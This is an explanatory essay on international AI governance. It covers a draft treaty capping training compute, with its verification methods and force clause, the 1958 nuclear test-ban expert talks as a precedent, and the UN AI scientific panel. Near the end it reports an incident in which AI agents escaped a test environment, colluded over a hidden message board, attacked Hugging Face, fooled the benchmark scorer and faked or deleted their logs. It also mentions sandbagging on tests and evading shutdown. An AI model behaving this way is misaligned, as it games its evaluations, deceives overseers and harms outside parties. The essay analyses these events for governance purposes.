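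Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence) and three on equipment. Security features in each chip could log what it does. Devices on the cables could copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Inspectors could instead rerun a sample of the declared work on computers they trust, and use power meters to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing at the site.

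| Method | Readiness |
| --- | --- |
| Satellite images, power use and sales records to find sites | Exists. Probably works down to about 10,000 chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Exists. Depends on how many insiders know, and how loyal they are |
| Cameras and resident inspectors | Cameras are standard in data centres. Foreign access needs an agreement |
| Chip register | Needs laws and cooperation more than new technology |
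| Power meters and rerunning work | Needs new sensors, trusted computers and tests for faked data |
| Devices on the cables | Needs design, manufacture and software to interpret the traffic |
| Security features in chips | Basic versions are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them |

Baker and colleagues think a state could probably evade the equipment-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing chip features a state could not quietly disable would take two to five years, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress towards them. They think refitting existing chips might take one to two years if governments were already tracking them.

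Until then, the treaty would rely on on-site inspectors and crude restrictions. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so inspectors could fit cables that are fast enough for answering questions but too slow for training. Scher and colleagues say this holds for the algorithms of 2025. Newer methods, which train a model largely on its own output, can work with less data exchange, so the restriction may stop working. If the agency can't tell what a cluster is doing, the draft requires the operator to switch it off.

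### Restricting research

A cap on computation would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less computation. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods, training with scattered or consumer hardware, other approaches to AI, and faster chips. The agency would ban some of this work and monitor the rest, and the ban would also cover teaching, funding and publishing the banned work.

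Article IX of the draft would let the agency check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking their jobs and whereabouts, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The United States already restricts the publication of some nuclear research. But when a magazine wanted to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government dropped its case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates free speech. An American ban on AI papers would raise the same unresolved question and cover a far larger field.

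Counting researchers also makes less sense once AI systems do research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports "meaningful design contributions coming from AI" to the company's most recent models. Scher and colleagues put few restrictions on running existing models because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that those models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They wrote that stronger models would require controls on use as well as training, and that controls on use would be more invasive. A treaty negotiated now would probably need controls on use.

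### From suspicion to a finding

The agency would depend heavily on its members' intelligence gathering. *Article X* requires members to use satellites and other surveillance to check on one another, and forbids them to hide from it. Anyone who reports a violation in good faith could claim asylum for themselves and their family.

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, and the agency's own analysts could prompt one, so no government would have to make the accusation publicly. That should help, since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. The draft is weaker in another respect, because the AI agency would need a majority vote to start an inspection, while a chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it. The inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, but it could object to individual inspectors,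 and the agency could inspect any one country at most 20 times a year.

A member can also file a complaint through a dispute procedure. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Ten thousand chips could finish a forbidden run within those five days, so the procedure is better suited to a site still under construction than to a run in progress.

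The draft also deals with the way North Korea escaped the nuclear treaty. A member must give twelve months' notice before leaving, compared with three under the nuclear treaty, and must hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines during that time. A state that left would still be open to attack if others had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. North Korea would presumably have refused to hand anything over, so the clause still depends on how the others would respond to a refusal.

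### Force without a Security Council vote

Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. These actions include "cyber operations to sabotage AI development, interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters", and military strikes on AI hardware.

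Under the draft treaty, an attack must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, states must first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to retaliate. The treaty's council reviews the attack afterwards, but the attacker does not need prior approval from it or the Security Council.

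The legal basis for using force is weak. The UN Charter prohibits force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is clearly about to happen, but a company training a model has not attacked anyone. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Members of the treaty could arguably consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but that consent would not cover states that never joined, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

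Supporters of the clause could reply that the law would have to change if superintelligence threatened everyone's lives. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. But that estimate concerns future AI in general and doesn't show that a given training run above 10²⁴ is dangerous. Developers had already trained dozens of models above that level by mid-2025.

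The draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A careless company could therefore expose its country to attack without trying to build one. The attacker would judge the evidence itself, as the United States did before it invaded Iraq in 2003, when its judgment was wrong. Evidence about computing would be harder to interpret than evidence about centrifuges, at least until the equipment-based checks work.

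Escalation is the other danger. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, and even a member might break it after losing a data centre worth billions. An attack on the United States or China would risk a war between nuclear powers. The clause is safest to use against a small country without a powerful ally, but such a country is the least likely to build superintelligence. Putting chips in a few declared places makes them easier to inspect but also easier to bomb, which gives governments a reason to keep some elsewhere.

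### Deterrence without a treaty

Threats of this kind could appear without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a name that echoes the cold war's mutual assured destruction. Under this dynamic, each great power holds back from AI projects that its rivals would find threatening, because it knows they could sabotage them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, not advocating attacks on data centres, and they suggest ways to keep it stable.

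*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip factories. The threat alone might deter countries from provocative projects.

This kind of deterrence is easier to put in place than the treaty, because it needs no negotiation and the states involved can already carry out cyberattacks. But the rivals haven't agreed on a limit. Under the draft, a government at least knows that 10²⁴ is too much. Without a treaty, it has to guess what the other side will tolerate, and the other side has to guess what a secretive project is for. Each also has a reason to bury and disguise its data centres, which the draft forbids. A victim might mistake a cyberattack for an ordinary fault and miss the warning, or mistake an accident for an attack and blame a rival.

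The earlier deterrence model shows what force could add. There, honesty pays if (*p* − *f*)*S* ≥ *g*, where *g* is the gain from cheating, *S* the penalty, and *p* and *f* the chances of a correct and a false accusation. Suppose that the others can also stop a run they detect, with probability *q*, before it yields anything. The condition becomes

(*p* − *f*)*S* ≥ (1 − *pq*)*g*

Let *f* be 5 percent and *q* 80 percent. If the others detect 90 percent of violations, the penalty needed falls from about 1.2 times the gain to a third of it. If they detect only 25 percent, it falls from five times the gain to four. Force therefore helps much more when detection is good. It also makes mistakes much more serious, because *f* now includes the chance of attacking an innocent country.

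### Whether a cap lasts as training gets cheaper

Even a cap that everyone obeyed would loosen over time as training became more efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual measure, effective compute, which is operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, the draft's limits would have to fall at the same rate just to keep models from improving.

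| Years after adoption | Effective compute of a 10²⁴ run | Cap needed to hold ability constant | Undeclared cluster needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 chips |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | Under 2 chips |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | Less than 1 chip |

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve, and the book's draft lets the agency's head lower it immediately for 30 days in an emergency. Lowering the limit is easy, but within three years the agency would be trying to police single chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider such policing undesirable even if it were possible, which is their main reason for restricting research. The limit is therefore only as reliable as the research ban, the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

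The threefold rate is an average, and progress can be faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly on fixed hardware, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a 33-fold gain, but on one narrow task that people had optimised intensively.

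A low cap might last longer than the table suggests. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones. The efficiency gains that companies measure on their largest models may therefore overstate what a developer could achieve under a cap of 10²⁴. However, the contest shows that small runs can also become much more efficient.

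OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text from the company's codebase after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026 scored about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 47 percent.

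In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then 7.1 times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in about half a year at the new rate, or roughly three years at the old one.

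This matters for a cap only if the gains came from efficiency, since a cap would have prevented gains from larger runs. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks efficiency accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. The post also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

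*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to larger runs all at once. If so, the new rate is partly a one-off and should not be projected far into the future. This fits OpenAI's account fairly well. But it is only mildly reassuring about a cap, because research that accumulates while training is limited could produce the same kind of jump once someone breaks the limit or the treaty ends.

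The scores also miss progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The draft's cap does count the operations used in that stage, so developers would have to fit both stages under it. OpenAI published the scores without the number of operations used to train each model, which outsiders would need to work out how much of the 2026 acceleration a cap would have stopped.

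## The test-ban scientists: agreeing on facts before negotiating

Nobody knows how well inspectors could detect a forbidden training run at a site with a thousand chips, so anyone drafting an AI treaty has to guess. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union were just as unsure whether they could detect underground nuclear tests, and they sent scientists to find out before the diplomats negotiated. The scientists agreed in under eight weeks, but their agreement was in trouble within five months. Governments did not adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) until 1996, and it is still not in force.

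### Geneva, summer 1958

The United States wanted a control system before any agreement on nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted a test ban first. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that experts first study whether anyone could monitor such a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political question, but agreed to the study in May. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviets saw the experts' meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to learn whether a treaty was feasible.

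Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account the CIA later released, the conference began with two days of manoeuvring, when the Soviets tried to get a promise that testing would end if the conference succeeded. The West refused, and the talks became mostly technical.

Explosions in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect from sound waves, radio signals and radioactive dust. Deep underground explosions give off only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. To tell them apart, the experts looked at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. The method required at least five stations to record a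 clear first movement. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear test, an American one called Rainier, with a force of 1.7 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT).

The number of stations needed depended on how small an explosion they had to identify. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts, backed up by existing earthquake stations. Western experts replied that a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake in its own station's records by switching a few wires. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts, a number the Soviet chairman, Yevgeni Fedorov, called unacceptable. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, suggested a compromise based on five kilotons.

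The experts agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land posts, 15 to 20 of them on Soviet territory, and about ten ships. Each post would need about 30 specialists. The network would identify at least 90 percent of seismic events of five kilotons or more. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year, whose sites inspectors might have to visit.

The report did not settle who would order those visits. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, and the Soviets wanted each case decided by a commission in which every member had a veto. The report also left open who would staff the posts, and by February 1959 the diplomats had deadlocked over that, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*. Critics such as Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a ban, complained that the experts had ignored deliberate cheating, although Scoville records that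 they did discuss shielding a bomb to suppress its radio signal.

Even so, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate on the basis of the report and to suspend American tests for a year. Formal talks opened on 31 October, ten weeks after the experts finished.

### New data in January

By Christmas the diplomats had agreed four articles of a treaty. But the three nuclear powers had all rushed to test before the talks began, and the American series, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that the new data showed the network would identify 90 percent of events only from about 20 kilotons upwards, and that keeping the limit at five kilotons would take far more posts. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that 700 to 3,000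 earthquakes a year could be mistaken for five-kiloton explosions.

Wadsworth later wrote that the news "spread a pall over the negotiations" (quoted in Jacobson and Stein, 1966, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*). Tsarapkin accused Washington of looking for an excuse to send ten times as many inspection teams. He also argued that political talks needed a fixed basis, because someone could always discover something new.

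His suspicion was understandable. The United States made the findings public the same day without a plan for dealing with them, and American opponents of a ban seized on them. Jacobson and Stein give a more ordinary explanation. Eisenhower thought he had to tell the truth, the data would have leaked anyway, and his officials could not have agreed on a reasonable proposal. They also fault the original report because the experts designed a worldwide underground network on the basis of one test, after declining to recommend a system for high-altitude explosions because they had no data.

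Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could reduce its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel put the likely reduction at about tenfold. The Soviets were outraged, and asked why a country that wanted a ban was working out how to cheat on one.

### Same explosions, different numbers

Moscow eventually agreed to let a technical working group look at the new data in November and December 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows how the two delegations drew opposite conclusions from the same explosions. Each derived a formula for the seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion of *Y* kilotons:

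- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The Soviets excluded readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 km from an explosion because they considered magnitudes at those distances unreliable, while the Americans included them. Richards and Zavales give the formulas that seismologists published decades later for the Nevada test site and the main Soviet site. The table applies all four formulas. The delegations also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

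| Explosion | American, 1959 | Soviet, 1959 | Nevada, published 1981 | Soviet site, published 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

The American and Soviet formulas of 1959 nearly agree at 20 kilotons but differ by more than half a magnitude at one kiloton. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so this difference led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 and the Soviets 3,000. In Nevada the answer lay between the two. At the Soviet site, where the West most feared cheating, explosions were easier to detect than even the Soviets had claimed. Nobody could have known this in 1959, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground.

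Barth observes that every scientist's position matched his nationality. This is the best evidence for the sceptical view that the whole exercise was a political negotiation. The 1958 conference also gives this view some support. Scoville counts three political concessions that the Soviets made in technical form: air-sampling flights with foreign observers on board, control posts on Soviet soil, and the principle of inspection. The five-kiloton limit was partly the result of bargaining. Jacobson and Stein suspect that Eisenhower's scientists gave overly optimistic advice because they hoped for a more orderly world.

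But politics doesn't explain everything the scientists did. The Soviets at first overstated how far away an explosion could be detected by its sound waves, but they accepted much shorter ranges after Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations from real tests. Hans Bethe, a physicist who openly supported a ban, presented the cavity theory alongside Latter, although it weakened the case for a ban. Barth found no evidence that the Americans were told to disagree with the Soviets, or that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments.

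The experts seem to have agreed where they had plenty of measurements and split by nationality where they had few. If so, governments that want experts to agree should pay for more measurements, preferably joint ones. In 1960 the two sides agreed in principle on joint seismic research, but the research required nuclear explosions, and they could not agree on safeguards to prevent those explosions from also serving as weapons tests.

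### A ban with a gap

The diplomats then haggled over how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept. The Americans came down from twenty to between eight and ten, and Khrushchev offered two or three. New research justified some of the American retreat. Seismologists found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not 100. Other results were discouraging. In December 1961 the United States exploded a bomb about 350 metres down in New Mexico, and the seismic data indicated a depth of 130 km, too deep for anything but an earthquake.

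The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed. In July 1963, after ten days of talks in Moscow, the two countries and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty provided for no inspectors and did not cover tests underground. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

Monitoring underground tests turned out to be much easier than either the experts of 1958 or their critics had thought. The first-movement method failed because background noise often hides the start of the signal. But in the early 1960s seismologists noticed that earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the earth's surface than explosions do. By the early 1970s it was clear that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion, whereas Romney had estimated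 100 to 500 a year. Richards and Zavales think that by the end of the 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network.

Better seismology in 1963 might still not have produced a full ban. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have ratified even the comprehensive treaty the United States proposed in 1962. The military chiefs supported the partial ban only on conditions that included an extensive underground testing programme.

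### Three rehearsals

Governments tried again more slowly. The Conference on Disarmament (1991), the Geneva forum where states negotiate arms treaties, dates its Group of Scientific Experts to a July 1976 decision. The group's full name limited it to cooperative ways "to detect and identify seismic events". Governments were to decide whether to ban tests and how good monitoring had to be, questions the 1958 experts had repeatedly strayed into.

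The group also tested its ideas in worldwide trials. In the first, in 1984, seismic stations exchanged basic readings such as the arrival times of waves. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. The third ran at full scale from 1 January 1995, while diplomats in the same forum were negotiating the treaty. *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer, 1995) used experience from this trial to help the group choose stations for the treaty. Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection technologies.

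The result was a network of 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary ones that send it on request. The total happens to be about the same as in the 1958 plan. The primary stations can detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, which by the Nevada formula is an explosion of roughly 0.15 kilotons. A larger explosion could go undetected if it were set off in a cavity, and identifying an event takes more data than detecting it.

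American and Chinese engineers could do something similar for AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI covers a far broader field, but a small group could take a single question, such as whether power meters and reruns of declared work would reveal a forbidden training run hidden among 10,000 chips. One team would hide the run and the other would look for it. Making evasion part of the exercise from the start should stop anyone from treating the subject as a sign of bad faith, as the Soviets treated the cavity theory.

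The findings on AI would probably go out of date faster than those in seismology. The relation between an explosion and its signal at a given site is fixed, so more research made monitoring easier. AI training methods keep changing, so a check that works one year could fail the next. The group would need to repeat its trials on a schedule, and governments would have to agree beforehand what to do when the results changed, which they had not done in 1959.

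### A working network without a treaty in force

India blocked consensus on the test-ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). So far 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, and more than 90 percent of the 337 facilities planned for the treaty's monitoring system are in service, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* (2026).

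The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, so any one of them can hold it up forever. No single government could do that to the ozone treaty, which did not depend on any named state. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

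The network detected all six North Korean tests. A preparatory commission in Vienna keeps it running, but *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that funding problems threaten the network. Countries have carried out fewer than twelve tests in the past thirty years, so the ban seems to restrain governments even though it has no legal force.

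The delay has prevented on-site inspections. The treaty settled the old dispute over who can order one by giving the decision to a 51-member council, where 30 votes are enough and no member has a veto, but the council cannot exist until the treaty takes effect. In late 2025 President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, and the United States and Russia each threatened to resume testing. Inspectors have no right to visit their test sites and check.

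## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote, giving a scientific panel the task of studying the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. This is a much wider subject than that of the experts of 1958, who had to answer one question about one kind of weapon. The resolution also created a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments hear the panel's findings and compare their approaches.

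### Forty experts and two days a year

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members can have the same nationality or employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

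Each year the panel must publish a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add short briefs on particular subjects. It works from existing research, and the resolution doesn't give it the power to inspect data centres or demand test results from companies or governments.

The UN provides staff for both bodies out of its existing resources. The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to donate, partly to pay for travel by delegates from developing countries. AI developers can therefore help fund the body that assesses their products, although the UN has to make the contributions public.

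Both bodies must leave out AI for military purposes. This excludes much of what matters for enforcement, because the strongest reason to cheat on an AI treaty would probably be to gain a military lead.

Neither body can negotiate rules. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary, so governments don't have to agree on the wording. The resolution comes closest to a negotiation when it requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments and reach agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The results feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue both bodies.

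The consensus of August 2025 lasted less than six months. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations. Ukraine objected to a Russian member, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The panel includes two Americans, despite their government's vote, and two Chinese experts.

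### The first assessment

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says the report synthesizes existing evidence and reflects a "broad consensus", and that members did not have to endorse every point. Governments did not edit the text, whereas they approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The AI panel can work faster and no state can weaken its findings, but no state has accepted them either. A full report is due in 2027.

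Much of the preliminary report concerns measurement. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Models sometimes score well because the answers were in their training data. A growing number of tests can't distinguish a very capable model from a better one because both score close to the maximum. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, so a model could score below its real ability on a test for dangerous skills, whether instructed to or on its own. An inspector deciding whether a model had crossed a capability threshold would face all of these problems.

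The panel also documents how few countries produce advanced AI:

| 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notable AI models released | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Private companies produced 91 percent of those models. According to the UN's trade and development body, which the panel cites, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance. Most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking places, and results from one country may not hold in another. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

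The report warns mainly of what the panel calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they make costly decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between one annual report and the next. The panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and suggests harder tests, research into how models work internally, and systematic reporting of incidents after release.

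Acting early also has a drawback, which the panel's phrase tends to obscure. A treaty that set a limit on AI based on the evidence available in July 2026 could go out of date as quickly as the 1958 control network did, unless it included a way to revise the limit.

The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. Its example of models that broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown came from laboratories. By then, a group of agents at OpenAI had been breaking out of its test environment since May, but the public did not yet know.

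### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores how well AI can exploit security weaknesses, to test its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. For the tests, the company had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests. Agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

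The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later reviewed the incident independently. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another, used an unsanctioned message board to exchange about 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. The agents coordinated to fool the program that scored the benchmark, and worked out how to fake, edit or delete the records of their actions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that no human directed the individual steps and that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems.

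The panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026, was about the Hugging Face incident. In it, the panel distinguishes ordinary errors from misalignment, in which a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what its user intended. Better training usually reduces errors, but greater skill can make a misaligned system worse, because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The panel thinks the incident is a documented case of misalignment, since the agents worked together to cheat on a test and hide the evidence, though nobody had asked them to.

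The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, draws two lessons. The immediate one is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and the more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It does not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen.

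Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem and neglects legal liability. They also ask why the panel chose this case first and say the panel itself is opaque. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had already rejected talk of "rogue" AI when OpenAI disclosed the incident. She blamed faulty reward functions, the rules that define which results count as success during a model's training.

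Khlaaf and the panel disagree less about the mechanism than they seem to, because the panel also names badly specified rewards as a source of misalignment. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the panel also lists failures in network isolation, passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response. The disagreement matters more for what governments should do. If the main cause was a badly secured test environment, each country can deal with its own companies through liability and security rules. If common training methods tend to produce this behaviour, every government has a reason to care how other countries' companies train their models.

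A weak test environment explains how the agents got out but not the concealment, which is the panel's best evidence. But a poorly designed score may also reward hiding things from the scorer, so the concealment could disappear once developers fixed the scoring. One incident can't settle this, though repeating the tests with better scoring, inside a secure network, would help.

### The International AI Safety Report

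Governments also have a source of shared evidence that is older than the UN panel. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a series of reports on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) is the second. An advisory panel had one representative from each of 29 nations, the UN, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EU, but the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content.

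The safety report has a narrower subject, which suits readers interested in dangerous capabilities. The UN panel also has to cover health, schools, farming, jobs and languages. The panel's advantage is that every UN member had a say in creating it, so a government can't dismiss it as the work of a group it didn't belong to.

Agreement between the safety report and the UN panel is weaker confirmation than it looks, because some of the same people are involved in both. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, is also involved in both. Bengio has warned publicly about loss of control for years, and a government that suspects him of exaggerating will not be persuaded by a second document with his name on it that reaches a similar conclusion.

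### Geneva, and a vote in November

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Representatives of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. The organisers had proposed four themes: AI's social and economic effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The safety theme also covered how different national rules could fit together.

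Such a meeting can't do much to settle disagreements. UN bodies usually meet for six hours a day, which gives a two-day meeting about twelve hours. If every delegation had spoken for five minutes, the speeches would have taken more than thirteen and a half hours, not counting companies or campaign groups. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea.

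Governments voted on the two bodies again in November 2026, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant gives 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft, which affirms the UN's central role in AI discussions and excludes military uses. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for developing countries to have wider access, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

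| Date | Decision in the General Assembly or its committee | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | American draft on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No vote |
| July 2024 | Chinese draft on helping countries build AI capacity | No vote |
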